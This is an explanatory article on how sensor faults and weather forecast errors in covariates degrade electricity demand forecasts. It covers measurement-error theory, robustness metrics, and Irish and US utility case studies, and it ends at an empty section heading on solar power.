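# Time-series forecasting with faulty inputs: covariate errors and their growth over the forecast horizon

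## What a forecaster is given, and how its inputs fail

Time-series forecasting estimates future values of a quantity from a dated record of its past, usually with help from other records. Electricity companies use it to forecast demand, and hydrologists use it to forecast river flow. Most current methods fit a model to old data, for which the outcomes are known, and then run it on current data. The old data tend to be clean, but current data come from sensors that break, feeds that run late and weather forecasts that turn out wrong, and these errors can end up in the forecast.

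A utility might forecast its electricity demand every midnight for each of the next 24 hours. Its forecaster, meaning the fitted model, takes four inputs: demand over the past weeks, readings from a temperature sensor, a weather service's temperature forecast for the coming day, and the calendar. Li (2022) explains why these inputs are usual in *Short Term Ex-ante Load Forecasting*, a dissertation that uses data from a medium-sized US utility. Human routine drives demand, so the hour, weekday and month help a good deal in predicting it. Temperature matters because people use heating and air conditioning. It tracks demand more closely than humidity or wind speed do, and weather services predict it better. The utility uses the forecast to decide which power stations to run and how much energy to buy for the next day, so a more accurate forecast saves money.

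### Target, covariates and horizon

The series to be forecast, here demand, is the *target*. Any other series given to the forecaster is a *covariate*, or exogenous input. *Unified Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a paper on the forecasting software Darts, classifies covariates by how far they extend in time. A *past covariate*, such as the sensor's readings, ends at the moment of forecasting. A *future covariate*, such as the calendar or the weather service's forecast, extends to the end of the forecast period. Temperature therefore enters the example twice, as a measurement and as a prediction.

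The *horizon* is the number of steps the forecast covers, here 24 hours. The *lead time* of a single step is its distance from the moment of forecasting, so in a midnight forecast the value for 6 pm has a lead time of 18 hours. Some evaluations hold the lead time fixed while the moment of forecasting changes. *Temperature forecast analysis for winter 2023*, from the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), uses a rolling horizon of four hours, so the value for noon comes from the forecast made at 8 am, and the value for 4 pm from the forecast made at noon.

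*LightGTS-Cov* (2026), a paper on forecasting with covariates, writes the forecaster as a function of three arguments. In slightly simpler notation, with $T$ for the last time step before the forecast and $H$ for the horizon:

$$\hat{y}_{T+1:T+H} = f\left(y_{1:T},\; x_{1:T},\; z_{T+1:T+H}\right)$$

Here $y$ is the target, the hat marks a prediction, $x$ contains the past covariates and $z$ contains the future ones. Recorded past temperatures go into $x$, and tomorrow's predicted temperatures go into $z$.

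The covariates in $z$ differ widely in reliability. The day of the week is known in advance, but tomorrow's temperature is an estimate. *LightGTS-Cov* nonetheless counts weather forecasts among its "future-known covariates". *$t_0$* (2026), which presents a foundation model (a forecaster pretrained on many series and applied to new ones without further training), goes further and defines known-future covariates as values observed over the horizon, which is true of the calendar but not of the weather. *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (2026) points out that a forecasting pipeline may also estimate the future covariates itself, instead of getting them from an outside service, and pass the estimates to the target forecaster.

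### Recursive and direct forecasts

Suppose the utility wants only the next three hours, and its model uses the last two hours of demand. A *recursive forecast* applies one fitted rule $g$ over and over, and feeds each prediction back as an input for the next:

$$\hat{y}_{T+1} = g(y_T, y_{T-1}), \qquad \hat{y}_{T+2} = g(\hat{y}_{T+1}, y_T), \qquad \hat{y}_{T+3} = g(\hat{y}_{T+2}, \hat{y}_{T+1})$$

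By the third hour, both demand inputs are predictions. This chain of predictions is called a *rollout*, and any error in an early prediction becomes an input error for later ones.

A *direct forecast* goes from observed data to each hour separately, for instance with one rule per lead time:

$$\hat{y}_{T+1} = g_1(y_T, y_{T-1}), \qquad \hat{y}_{T+2} = g_2(y_T, y_{T-1}), \qquad \hat{y}_{T+3} = g_3(y_T, y_{T-1})$$

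No prediction returns as an input. (The formulas leave out the covariates, which either design can take as well.)

Many foundation models also forecast recursively, but in larger steps. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026), a review, describes a family of "decoder-only" models that predict the next patch, a block of consecutive values, from the context before it. Numerical weather prediction (NWP), the physical simulation of the atmosphere, is recursive too. A computer solves the equations for a short step ahead and starts the next step from that solution, and Li notes that errors accumulate along the way. The utility's temperature forecast therefore already contains errors that accumulated in the weather model.

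### Four ways for an input to be wrong

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) sorts sensor faults by their effect on the record. *Value faults* change the recorded numbers, *timing faults* change when the numbers appear to have occurred, and *availability faults* remove information. Future covariates add *forecast error*, which occurs even when the equipment works. The table shows invented examples for five hours in which the true temperature was 18, 20, 22, 24 and 26 °C.

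| Class | Fault | What the record holds (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Noise | 19.1, 18.7, 22.6, 25.3, 25.2 |
| Value | Constant offset | 20, 22, 24, 26, 28 |
| Value | Growing drift | 18, 20.5, 23, 25.5, 28 |
| Value | Attenuation, by half around an average of 22 | 20, 21, 22, 23, 24 |
| Value | Spike | 18, 20, 60, 24, 26 |
| Timing | Shift, one hour late | 16, 18, 20, 22, 24 |
| Timing | Stretch, to twice the length | 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 |
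| Availability | Stuck sensor | 18, 20, 20, 20, 20 |
| Availability | Missing readings | 18, 20, –, –, 26 |
| Forecast error | Forecast too cool in the afternoon | 18, 20, 21, 22, 23 |

**Value faults.** A failing battery is a common source of noise. Teh, Kempa-Liehr and Wang note in *Sensor data quality* that sensors tend to give unstable readings towards the end of their battery life. Wear causes drift, in which the measured value slowly moves away from the true one. A deteriorated sensor may also measure high values and fast swings less accurately than small ones, which attenuates the recorded signal. As an example of a spike, Jesus, Casimiro and Oliveira (2017), in *A Survey on Data Quality for Dependable Monitoring in Wireless Sensor Networks*, describe a light meter that takes a reading just as a camera flash goes off.

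Jesus and colleagues use "drift" for a deviation that changes over time and "offset" for one that stays constant. But the fault that Windmann and colleagues label "Drift" in their tests is a constant offset over the whole input window.

**Timing faults** come from clocks and from the transmission of records. A control system that enters readings late shifts the series, and a sensor whose clock runs at the wrong rate stretches or compresses it. Time-zone errors cause larger shifts. *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (Miller, Arjunan and colleagues, 2020) reports on a contest to predict the hourly energy use of 1,448 buildings at 16 sites. The organisers cleaned the data as little as possible to resemble real working conditions, so naturally occurring faults remained. The winning team corrected time zones and filled in missing weather readings before fitting any models, and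 the fifth-placed team removed long streaks of constant values. Miller and colleagues conclude that this kind of preparation accounted for much of the difference between the good entries and the rest.

**Availability faults.** An anemometer that ices up gives the same wind speed for hours. Wind and rain can weaken a radio link until messages get lost. A message that arrives damaged usually becomes a gap too because, as Jesus and colleagues explain, communication protocols detect the corruption and discard the message. Most forecasters need a number in every position, so the software between the sensor and the forecaster often fills gaps by repeating the last valid reading. The missing temperatures in the table then both become 20, and a gap looks the same as a stuck sensor in the record.

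The target data can also arrive late. East Bay Community Energy, a Californian electricity supplier, has to calculate its demand by adding up its customers' meter readings. Ait-Laoussine and Palazzi (2021), in *Load forecasting, weather anomalies, data access are key to managing the grid*, write that it had 97% of its customers' data within five days. A day-ahead forecast made from such data has to predict demand most of a week beyond the latest readings.

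**Forecast error in future covariates.** AEMO defines temperature forecast error as the forecast minus the actual value, so a positive error means that the forecast was too warm. Errors arise partly because the atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the measured starting state grow into large ones. Li cites a limit of about ten days for useful NWP forecasts in the middle latitudes. The forecast may also be out of date when it reaches the utility, because large simulations take time to run and distribute.

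Measurement inconsistencies are input errors that arise even though every instrument works. For example, a replacement temperature sensor may read a degree higher than the old one from the day it is installed, because it is calibrated differently or mounted on a sunnier wall. Jesus and colleagues say that a sensor needs calibration every time it moves to a different environment. *The Building Data Genome Project 2* (2020), which documents much of the data behind the building contest, lists conversion factors for a range of energy units; one kBTU (a thousand British thermal units) is 0.293 kilowatt-hours. If a meter switches from kilowatt-hours to kBTU and nobody converts the readings, consumption seems to rise 3.4-fold overnight.

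Two providers may also disagree. According to an AEMO report on power outages, quoted by the Australian news site RenewEconomy, the operator's demand forecasts for South Australia used the equally weighted average of two companies' weather forecasts. Suppose one company's forecasts are usually two degrees warmer than the other's. If the warmer feed drops out and the software uses only the other, the input falls by a degree with no change in the weather. This step looks much like an offset fault, but the values before and after it may both be good by their own standard.

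### Measuring the damage

The usual yardstick is the *mean squared error* (MSE), the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\hat{y}_{T+h} - y_{T+h}\right)^2$$

An evaluation averages the squared error over many forecasts. Squaring makes one miss of 40 megawatts (MW) count as much as sixteen misses of 10 MW. Work on electricity demand also commonly uses the mean absolute error, which averages the sizes of the misses without squaring them, and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which does the same after expressing each miss as a percentage of the actual value.

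The *clean error* of a model is its test error when all inputs are intact. Windmann and colleagues then corrupt the inputs, leave the outcomes alone, and divide:

$$\text{degradation ratio} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{faulty inputs}}}{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{clean inputs}}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the fault did no harm on average, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled the squared error. Doubling the squared error increases the typical error in megawatts by only about 41%, since the square root of 2 is about 1.41. Ratios from studies that use different error measures therefore can't be compared directly.

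The *history-only floor* is the error of a forecaster that receives the target's past and no covariates. It is a floor on performance because a utility can always fall back on such a model. A forecaster whose error with faulty covariates is above that figure would do better without them. Faults in covariates cannot change the floor, but faults in the demand record can. The tests of Windmann and colleagues also corrupt the target's own history, so their ratios do not isolate the effect of covariates.

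The ratio is misleading on its own. In an invented example, two models forecast the utility's demand and the temperature sensor breaks. The fault raises model A's MSE from 400 MW² (a typical error of 20 MW) to 800, and model B's from 1,000 to 1,100. A's ratio is 2 and B's is 1.1, so B looks much more robust, yet A is more accurate with a broken sensor than B is with a working one. If the history-only floor is 900, only A is below it, with or without the fault.

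B has a low ratio partly because its output barely depends on temperature, so temperature errors have little effect on its forecasts, but accurate temperatures also do little to improve them. Its large clean error, which is the denominator, lowers the ratio further. This also happens with real models. On data from an electricity transformer, Windmann and colleagues found the lowest worst-case ratio in a recurrent network whose error under faults was well above that of a simple linear model. A low ratio is therefore useful only when read alongside the two errors used to calculate it.

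### Which weather to test with

The errors also depend on what the tester uses for $z$. In a *perfect-forecast test* (ex post, "after the event"), the forecaster receives the temperatures that later occurred. In an *operational test* (ex ante, "before the event"), it receives the temperature forecast that was available at the time. Only the operational test measures the errors the utility will experience. Li argues that the perfect-forecast test is still useful because comparing the two tests shows whether the inaccuracy comes mainly from the model or from its inputs.

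East Bay Community Energy made that comparison after a heat wave in August 2020, when California's grid operator imposed rotating power cuts for the first time in nearly twenty years. The supplier's demand forecasts had been unusually poor, with an error of about 5% in the peak hours of 15 August. Ait-Laoussine and Palazzi, who worked for the supplier and for the company that made its forecasts, report that the two firms reran the same models with the actual weather. The error fell well below 3%, and for 15 August the reduction was nearly 70%. The temperature forecast therefore caused most of that day's error, but the grid operator classed the weather as a once-in-thirty-years event, so the same share may not hold on ordinary days.

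Many published accuracy figures come from perfect-forecast tests, sometimes for good reason. Contestants in the building competition received the observed weather for the whole test period because their task was to estimate what a building would have consumed without a renovation, and that weather had already happened. Tomorrow's weather is unknown when a utility forecasts tomorrow's demand, yet Li finds that most academic work on demand forecasting uses actual weather, and attributes this largely to a shortage of archived weather forecasts. An operational test needs an archive that records when each weather forecast was issued. If a test of demand forecasts made at midnight uses temperature forecasts issued twelve hours later, at noon, the lead time for the afternoon shrinks to a few hours and the result looks better than the utility could have achieved.

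## How an error in a covariate reaches the forecast

One covariate and one forecast step are enough to show most of what can happen. Suppose the utility's demand $y$ depends on the temperature $x$ in a straight line, with both measured as differences from their averages:

$$y = \beta x + \varepsilon$$

The slope $\beta$ is the extra demand per degree, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of demand that temperature does not explain. In operation, the utility gives the forecaster a reading $W = x + u$ instead of $x$ itself. The sensor error $u$ has mean zero and is independent of both $x$ and $\varepsilon$, which statisticians call *classical* measurement error. The standard deviations of $x$, $u$ and $\varepsilon$ are $\sigma_x$, $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon$.

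### One noisy input, three forecasters

A linear forecaster multiplies $W$ by some slope $b$, so its error is

$$bW - y = -(\beta - b)x + bu - \varepsilon$$

The three parts are independent of one another, and their mean squares therefore add up:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = (\beta-b)^2\sigma_x^2 + b^2\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

The last term does not depend on the slope $b$. The other two make up the extra squared error. With a small slope, the forecast responds too little to real changes in temperature, but increasing the slope passes more sensor noise on to the forecast.

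A *clean-trained* forecaster, fitted to accurate temperatures, has $b = \beta$. Its extra error is $\beta^2\sigma_u^2$.

A *noise-trained* forecaster learns from readings of the same noisy sensor that it will use later. Least squares picks the $b$ with the smallest total, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$b = \lambda\beta, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_u^2}$$

Since $(1-\lambda)\sigma_x^2 = \lambda\sigma_u^2$, the two terms add up to $\lambda\beta^2\sigma_u^2$. A forecaster that ignores the covariate has $b = 0$ and an extra error of $\beta^2\sigma_x^2$.

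The table gives the extra squared error in MW² when demand rises by 2 MW per degree and temperature has a standard deviation of 5 °C.

| Sensor noise $\sigma_u$ (°C) | Clean-trained | Noise-trained | Covariate ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 13.8 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 7 | 196 | 66 | 100 |

With 2 °C of noise, the sensor still improves the forecast substantially, and how the utility trained its model makes little difference. At 5 °C, the clean-trained forecaster does no better than a model with no temperature input, and at 7 °C it does far worse. The noise-trained forecaster always keeps its error below 100 because it gives the sensor less weight as the noise grows. Constant offsets follow the same formula, so an offset of 5 °C also adds 100 to the clean-trained forecaster's error. Refitting the model's intercept would remove that error completely.

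In practice, forecasting models are usually trained on one kind of input and run on another. Sangrody, Sarailoo and colleagues (2017), in *On the Performance of Forecasting Models in the Presence of Input Uncertainty*, note that energy forecasters generally train their models on observed weather and run them on forecast weather.

### Attenuation helps a forecaster

The shrinking of the slope from $\beta$ to $\lambda\beta$ is called *attenuation*, and Carroll and Ruppert (2002) call $\lambda$ the attenuation factor or reliability ratio. Attenuation is a problem in medical research, where a noisy measure of diet makes the effect of diet on disease look too small. A forecaster that will only ever have noisy readings does not need the true slope. Carroll, Delaigle and Hall explain in *Nonparametric Prediction in Measurement Error Models* that predicting $y$ requires only the average of $y$ for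 a given reading, which ordinary regression on the noisy data estimates without correction.

This holds only while future errors have the same distribution as the training errors. Suppose the utility trains its model on temperatures with a noise of 5 °C, which gives a slope of 1, and then installs a better sensor with a noise of 2 °C. The extra error is now 25 + 4 = 29, while a model trained on clean data would have 16. The spread of the temperatures must also stay the same, since $\lambda$ depends on $\sigma_x$. Carroll and Ruppert warn against using a $\lambda$ estimated from other data, and compare two nutrition studies that used the same questionnaire. The variance of differences between measurements, which reflects the questionnaire's error, was 47 in the first study and 45 in the second. The variance of their sums, which also reflects how much people's diets differ, was 152 in the first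 and 296 in the second. Similarly, a slope fitted over a whole year can be wrong for a single season, because temperatures within that season may have a different spread.

Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, tested such mismatches in simulations of medical models that predict the probability of a disease. They scored the models by the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), known as the Brier score. With equally noisy measurements in training and use, the score rose only from 0.217 to 0.218. With noisier measurements in use, it rose from 0.204 to 0.257 on average. About half of the simulated patients had the disease, so a model that ignored the measurement and gave everyone a probability of 50% would have scored 0.25. The mismatched models therefore did worse on average than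 if they had ignored the measurement, as in the bottom row of the table.

Their models also gave probabilities that were too extreme. The linear example has the same defect. With $\lambda = 0.5$, when a model trained on clean data forecasts 10 MW above average, the forecast should be only 5 MW above average.

### When history already predicts the covariate

The utility's forecaster also uses past demand, which reflects past temperatures, and past temperatures help to predict today's. So a model without a temperature input still has some information about today's temperature. If $\sigma_{x|h}^2$ is the variance of $x$ given the history, the history-only forecaster has an extra error of only $\beta^2\sigma_{x|h}^2$.

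The clean-trained forecaster does not get this benefit. It had the exact temperature during training, so an estimate from past demand was redundant and received no weight. Its extra error remains $\beta^2\sigma_u^2$, and it is less accurate than the history-only forecaster when $\sigma_u$ exceeds $\sigma_{x|h}$.

If the estimate from history has a correlation of 0.9 with the actual temperature, 19% of the variance remains unexplained, and $\sigma_{x|h}$ is about 2.2 °C. Sensor noise of 2.2 °C, rather than 5 °C, is then enough to make the covariate harmful. With noise of 5 °C, the extra error is 100 for the clean-trained forecaster, 19 for the history-only one and 16 for the noise-trained one.

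The noise-trained forecaster does well because it moves most of its weight from the sensor to the history. Carroll and Ruppert show that the attenuation factor becomes

$$\lambda_1 = \frac{\sigma_{x|h}^2}{\sigma_{x|h}^2+\sigma_u^2}$$

which is 0.16 here, and that the other input's coefficient absorbs part of the missing effect. Attenuation is not guaranteed for every coefficient, though. With correlated inputs, according to *Random measurement error*, noise can shrink a coefficient, enlarge it or leave it unchanged.

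Hu and Ai (2026), in *Exogenous Dropout*, trained neural networks on clean data to forecast electricity prices in five markets, then added noise to each covariate with a standard deviation equal to the covariate's own ($\sigma_u = \sigma_x$). The MSE of one network, TimeXer, was 17.9% below the history-only floor with clean covariates and 34.3% above it with noisy ones. Another network, DAG, went from 27.5% below to 32.2% above. The noise therefore raised DAG's MSE by about 2.2 times as much as the clean covariates had lowered it, whereas the simple formula without history predicts a ratio of 1 at this noise level. Overlap between the price history and the covariates would explain a ratio above 1, although the formula is only a rough guide to networks with several covariates.

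Training with noise does not restore the lost information. *SLiDE (2026)*, which presents a forecasting model of the same name, reports results for models retrained on noisy future covariates, where the noise had half the standard deviation of each covariate. At this noise level, $\lambda$ in the linear example without history would be 0.8, and even the noise-trained forecaster would lose 20% of the covariate's value. On one benchmark, two models that had beaten SLiDE with clean inputs lost so much accuracy that they fell behind it. A model can have a low error on clean inputs because it relies heavily on a covariate, and it then has more accuracy to lose when that covariate is noisy.

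### Errors in a good forecast have a different structure

A weather forecast differs from a noisy sensor reading. When forecasters are unsure about tomorrow, a well-calibrated forecast stays close to the seasonal average, and the actual temperature scatters around it:

$$x = F + v$$

Here $F$ is the forecast, and the error $v$ is independent of $F$, whereas the classical error $u$ was independent of the truth $x$. This reversed version is called Berkson error, after the statistician Joseph Berkson, who discussed it in 1950. Freedman (2018), in *Berkson measurement error in epidemiology*, gives Berkson's laboratory example, in which a technician pipettes a set volume into a test tube and the actual volume varies around the setting. Freedman adds that values from a prediction equation also have this kind of error. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes another case, a radon study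 that assigned the area average to people without their own measurements.

Substituting $F + v$ for $x$ gives

$$y = \beta F + \beta v + \varepsilon$$

The best slope for $F$ is still $\beta$. A model trained on observed temperatures already has this slope, so retraining it on archived forecasts leaves the extra error at $\beta^2\sigma_v^2$. This error can't exceed the extra error from ignoring the covariate, because $\sigma_x^2 = \sigma_F^2 + \sigma_v^2$, which makes $\sigma_v$ at most $\sigma_x$. The 196 in the table therefore cannot occur with a calibrated forecast.

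The utility can tell the two kinds of error apart by the spread of its temperature data. If the standard deviation is 5 °C for actual temperature and 3 °C for the error, it is 5.8 °C for sensor readings and only 4 °C for calibrated forecasts. The loss of spread can be severe. In a dietary study that Freedman uses as an example, actual potassium intake varied nearly twice as much as predicted intake on a logarithmic scale.

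Multiplying the sensor reading $W$ by $\lambda$ turns its classical error into Berkson error, because $\lambda W$ is the best linear estimate of the temperature. Statisticians call this *regression calibration*. A clean-trained forecaster that receives $\lambda W$ outputs $\beta\lambda W$, the same as a noise-trained forecaster that receives $W$. The utility can therefore correct the input instead of retraining the model, as long as the response is linear.

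Meteorologists have long had names for the two ways of training. The "perfect prog" method fits a relationship to observed variables and then treats the weather model's output as perfect, according to the Glossary of Meteorology's *Perfect prognostic* entry. Model output statistics (MOS) fits the relationship to the weather model's forecasts instead. Marzban, Sandgathe and Kalnay compared the two methods mathematically in *Utilizing Reanalysis Data in MOS or Perfect Prog* and expect MOS to have the lower mean squared error, though in their linear example that advantage disappears if the forecasts are already calibrated.

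Fay and Ringwood (2010), in *On the Influence of Weather Forecast Errors in Short-Term Load Forecasting Models*, give three reasons to train on actual weather rather than on forecasts. Forecast errors in the training data can bias the fitted parameters, forecast archives are often incomplete, and forecasts improve over the years. Bias is more of a concern with classical errors than with calibrated forecasts, but improving forecasts are a real problem for a model trained on noisy inputs, as the example of the new sensor showed. When Fay and Ringwood added simulated forecast errors in their test on Irish demand, the best single model was one without weather inputs. However, they generated those errors at random around the actual weather, which gives the errors roughly the classical structure and can exaggerate the harm if real forecasts are well calibrated.

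Some faulty inputs fit neither description. A temperature record that arrives hours late varies as much as the true temperature and has some correlation $\rho$ with it. So does the raw output of a single weather simulation, which typically contains realistic swings even at lead times where it can no longer place them on the right day. For such inputs the clean-trained forecaster's extra error is

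$$2(1-\rho)\,\beta^2\sigma_x^2$$

Using the input is worse than ignoring it when $\rho$ is below one half. When a sensor has been stuck at an old reading for weeks, $\rho$ is near zero, so with the numbers above the stuck value adds about 200 to the forecast's mean squared error. Replacing it with the seasonal average would halve that increase.

### Curved responses turn noise into bias

So far, random errors in temperature have made the forecast less accurate without making it too high or too low on average. This changes when the response curves. Because of heating and air conditioning, demand is lowest at some comfortable temperature $T_0$ and rises on both sides. A simple version is

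$$y = c(x-T_0)^2 + \varepsilon$$

With $T_0 = 18$ °C and $c = 0.5$, a true temperature of 24 °C adds 18 MW to demand. If a noisy sensor reads 22 or 26 °C with equal probability, a model with the correct curve predicts an added 8 or 32 MW, which averages 20 MW. The forecast is 2 MW too high on average, even though the sensor's errors average zero. For any independent error with mean zero, the average prediction rises by $c\sigma_u^2$.

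With a calibrated weather forecast, the bias has the opposite sign. If the forecast is 24 °C and the actual temperature is 22 or 26 °C, demand averages 20 MW, but the model puts 24 °C into its curve and predicts 18 MW. It underpredicts by $c\sigma_v^2$ on average because it leaves out the extra demand on days hotter or colder than forecast.

Training on forecasts helps here, because a model fitted to $F$ learns the missing $c\sigma_v^2$ as part of its constant term. But the correction is only right for one level of forecast error. A model trained on day-ahead forecasts adds too little when it receives the less certain forecasts for next week. Regression calibration also leaves out $c\sigma_v^2$, because even the best estimate of the temperature omits the variation around it.

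Real demand curves often look more like two slopes with a flat stretch between them than like a parabola. The bias is then largest near the bends. For example, demand might be flat up to 18 °C and rise by 2 MW per degree above that. If the temperature forecast is 18 °C and the actual temperature is equally likely to be 2 °C higher or lower, the demand forecast is too low by 2 MW on average. At 24 °C, the same errors cancel out and cause no bias.

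### From one slope to a neural network

A neural network has no single slope, but for small errors it behaves like a linear model around each input. Let $x$ now stand for all the covariate values that the network receives, such as 168 hourly temperatures, and let $f(x)$ be its forecast for one lead time. For a small error $u$,

$$f(x+u) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot u$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists how much the forecast changes per unit of change in each value, so it does the work that $\beta$ did before. If the errors are independent of one another and of the data, have mean zero and share the variance $\sigma_u^2$, the extra squared error is approximately

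$$\sigma_u^2\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2$$

provided that the network has no systematic error on clean inputs. With a single input and a constant slope this is again $\beta^2\sigma_u^2$. The difference is that a network's sensitivity can vary. It may be high on a hot afternoon and close to zero on a mild night.

When a forecast uses many inputs, its error also depends on whether the input errors cancel. Suppose the forecast depends on the average of 24 hourly temperature readings, at 2 MW per degree. If the readings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 °C, they add about 4 MW² to the forecast's mean squared error. If all 24 readings share the same error, they add 100 MW². Fay and Ringwood found that the errors in Irish temperature forecasts stay on one side of the actual value for long periods, because weather fronts arrive earlier or later than predicted. Averaging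 over a day removes little of this kind of error.

Cancellation may also explain an exception in Hu and Ai's results. On data from a Chilean reservoir, DAG's MSE was 19.7% below the history-only floor with clean covariates and 13.4% below it with noisy ones. The added noise was independent, so a network that averages over many days of rainfall and inflow would have removed much of it.

The largest possible effect depends on the steepest gradient. If $L$ is the largest gradient norm anywhere between the true input and the faulty one, then

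$$|f(x+u)-f(x)| \le L\,\lVert u\rVert$$

The forecast moves this far only if the error points in the direction of the gradient. For 168 inputs, an error of the same size in a random direction typically has about a thirteenth of the effect. But some ordinary faults come close to the worst direction. In the daily-average example, a constant offset matches it exactly.

The linear approximation becomes inaccurate for large faults. On the parabola above, the gradient at 22 °C is 4 MW per degree, so for a spike to 60 °C the approximation gives an increase of 152 MW in the forecast. The actual increase is 874 MW. The approximation can also overestimate the effect of a large error, because many networks contain units that *saturate*, meaning that their output levels off for large inputs. Even where the gradient is zero, a large error can change the forecast by moving the input from a flat part of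 the curve to a steep one.

Many networks also rescale each input series by subtracting the mean of the current window and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes a constant offset, along with any information in the temperature level. A spike, however, changes every rescaled value in the window. If 24 readings have a mean of 22 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C, replacing one 22 with 60 raises the standard deviation to 8.2 °C. The other 23 readings are correct, but their variations reach the network at little more than a third of their usual size. A gradient calculated with the mean and standard deviation held constant does not include this effect.

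### Why clean training produces high sensitivity

Training reduces a network's error on the training data. If a covariate was always accurate in that data, $\sigma_u$ was zero, and a steep gradient did not add to the error. In the linear formula, only $(\beta-b)^2\sigma_x^2$ remains, which is smallest at the full slope, $b=\beta$. Adding noise to the covariate during training restores the $\sigma_u$ term, which in a network acts as a penalty on the squared gradient.

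A model trained on clean data can also learn to ignore inputs that would serve as backups. If temperature is slightly more informative than the history, the fit can put nearly all the weight on temperature, even though the history would have done almost as well. Hu and Ai point out that common network designs don't limit how much a covariate can influence the forecast, so a corrupted one can in principle move it arbitrarily far. Their remedy, exogenous dropout, sets whole covariates to zero at random during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them.

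Relying less on a covariate makes forecasts worse when the covariate is accurate. The forecaster trained with a noise of 5 °C has an extra error of 25 on days when the sensor works perfectly, while the clean-trained one has none. Suppose the sensor works perfectly on 90% of days and has a noise of 7 °C on the other 10%. The clean-trained forecaster averages an extra error of 19.6, and the best single slope only reduces this to 16.4. If sensor faults could be identified as they occurred, a forecaster could use the full slope on good days and the reduced one on bad days, for an average of 6.6.

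## What imperfect weather forecasts cost

The error added by an imperfect weather forecast is the difference between a model's error in an operational test and its error in a perfect-forecast test. Fay and Ringwood had many years of Irish demand data but only a short archive of weather forecasts for Dublin airport. They used the archive to learn what the forecast errors looked like, then generated artificial forecasts for 1986 to 2000.

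### Irish electricity demand

Earlier studies had simulated forecast errors by adding independent random noise to the actual temperature. Fay and Ringwood wanted to simulate errors that persist from one weather front to the next, as real ones do in Ireland. They smoothed the temperature record and marked its local highs and lows as turning points. They described the error between two turning points by its average (the level error), its standard deviation (the shape error) and a random remainder. The temperature errors they generated this way had about the same hour-to-hour correlation as the real ones.

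For each hour of the day, they trained four neural networks on actual weather. One used three days of temperatures, one used wind and cloud, one used only the demand of the previous two days, and one used all of these inputs. With actual weather, the temperature network and the all-inputs network performed best. With artificial forecasts, both did worse than the demand-only network, whose MAPE of 2.27% is the baseline for forecasting without weather data in this test.

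To remedy this, Fay and Ringwood combined the four forecasts in a weighted average, with weights that depend on how large each network's errors are and how strongly they correlate with the other networks' errors. They left the networks unchanged but calculated the weights from the errors the networks make with forecast weather. The combination had a MAPE of 2.15%, about 5% below the floor. Weights calculated from errors made with actual weather gave a much worse result.

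The best weights for combining two networks can change when weather forecasts replace actual weather. Suppose a temperature network has an error variance of 400 MW² with actual weather and 800 MW² with forecast weather, while a demand-only network always has 600 MW². If their errors are independent, the best weight for the temperature network is 0.6 with actual weather and 0.43 with forecast weather. Keeping the weight at 0.6 with forecast weather gives the combination an error variance of 384 MW², compared with 343 MW² at the best weight.

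Fay and Ringwood put the general effect of weather forecast errors at about 1%. Earlier studies of other power systems had attributed 17% to 60% of the error in demand forecasts to the weather forecast. Their Irish data cover only working days from January to March, in a mild climate, so Fay and Ringwood's low figure may not apply to places with hot summers.

### Choosing a model with the weather it will get

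The US utility in Li's dissertation had bought six years of real temperature forecasts, issued at 7 am for every hour of the next day. Li used them to compare 100 regression models in each of three supply areas. The models differed in how many recent hourly temperatures, from none to 24, and how many daily averages they included. Li fitted them to actual temperatures from 2013 and 2014, then chose the best model on data from 2015 and 2016, once with actual temperatures as input and once with forecasts. Li tested both choices by using them to forecast demand in 2017 and 2018 from temperature forecasts.

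| | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly lags in the model chosen with actual weather | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Its MAPE in 2015–16 with actual weather | 4.10% | 3.29% | 3.75% |
| Its MAPE in 2015–16 with forecasts | 6.15% | 6.00% | 6.08% |
| Hourly lags in the model chosen with forecasts | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Later MAPE of the model chosen with actual weather | 5.77% | 5.84% | 5.74% |
| Later MAPE of the model chosen with forecasts | 5.66% | 5.48% | 5.78% |

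Replacing actual temperatures with forecasts raised the error by 50% to 82%, a far larger increase than in Ireland. In all three areas, the model that performed best with forecasts used fewer recent temperatures than the one that performed best with actual temperatures. When the utility forecasts demand for 6 pm tomorrow, the temperatures at 5 pm and 4 pm are also forecasts. Each additional lag therefore adds some information and some error, which Li calls the "signal-error trade-off", but a test with actual temperatures leaves out that error.

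Choosing the model with weather forecasts lowered the later error in two areas and raised it slightly in the third, for an average improvement of 2.4%. This takes no more computation than the usual method. However, it recovers only a small part of the accuracy lost to weather errors, and most of that loss remains whichever of the 100 models the utility uses.

Li also tried switching between demand models from hour to hour. Temperature forecasts tend to be worse when they predict a rapid change, and in the hours after sunrise and around sunset. A neural network predicted the size of the temperature error from such factors, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual errors in the first area. For each range of predicted error, Li used the demand model that had done best in that range. This test covered only hours with a forecast below 55 °F or above 70 °F (about 13 and 21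 °C), when demand is most sensitive to temperature.

Over all those hours, switching improved on a single operationally chosen model by 0.8%. Most of the benefit came from a few difficult hours. In the first area, the MAPE over the 376 hours with the largest predicted errors was 7.98% with switching and 8.79% without it. The models that did best in such hours mostly used three or four recent temperatures instead of one. Spreading the weight over several hours may help when a temperature change arrives an hour early or late.

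### Solar power under simulated weather errors

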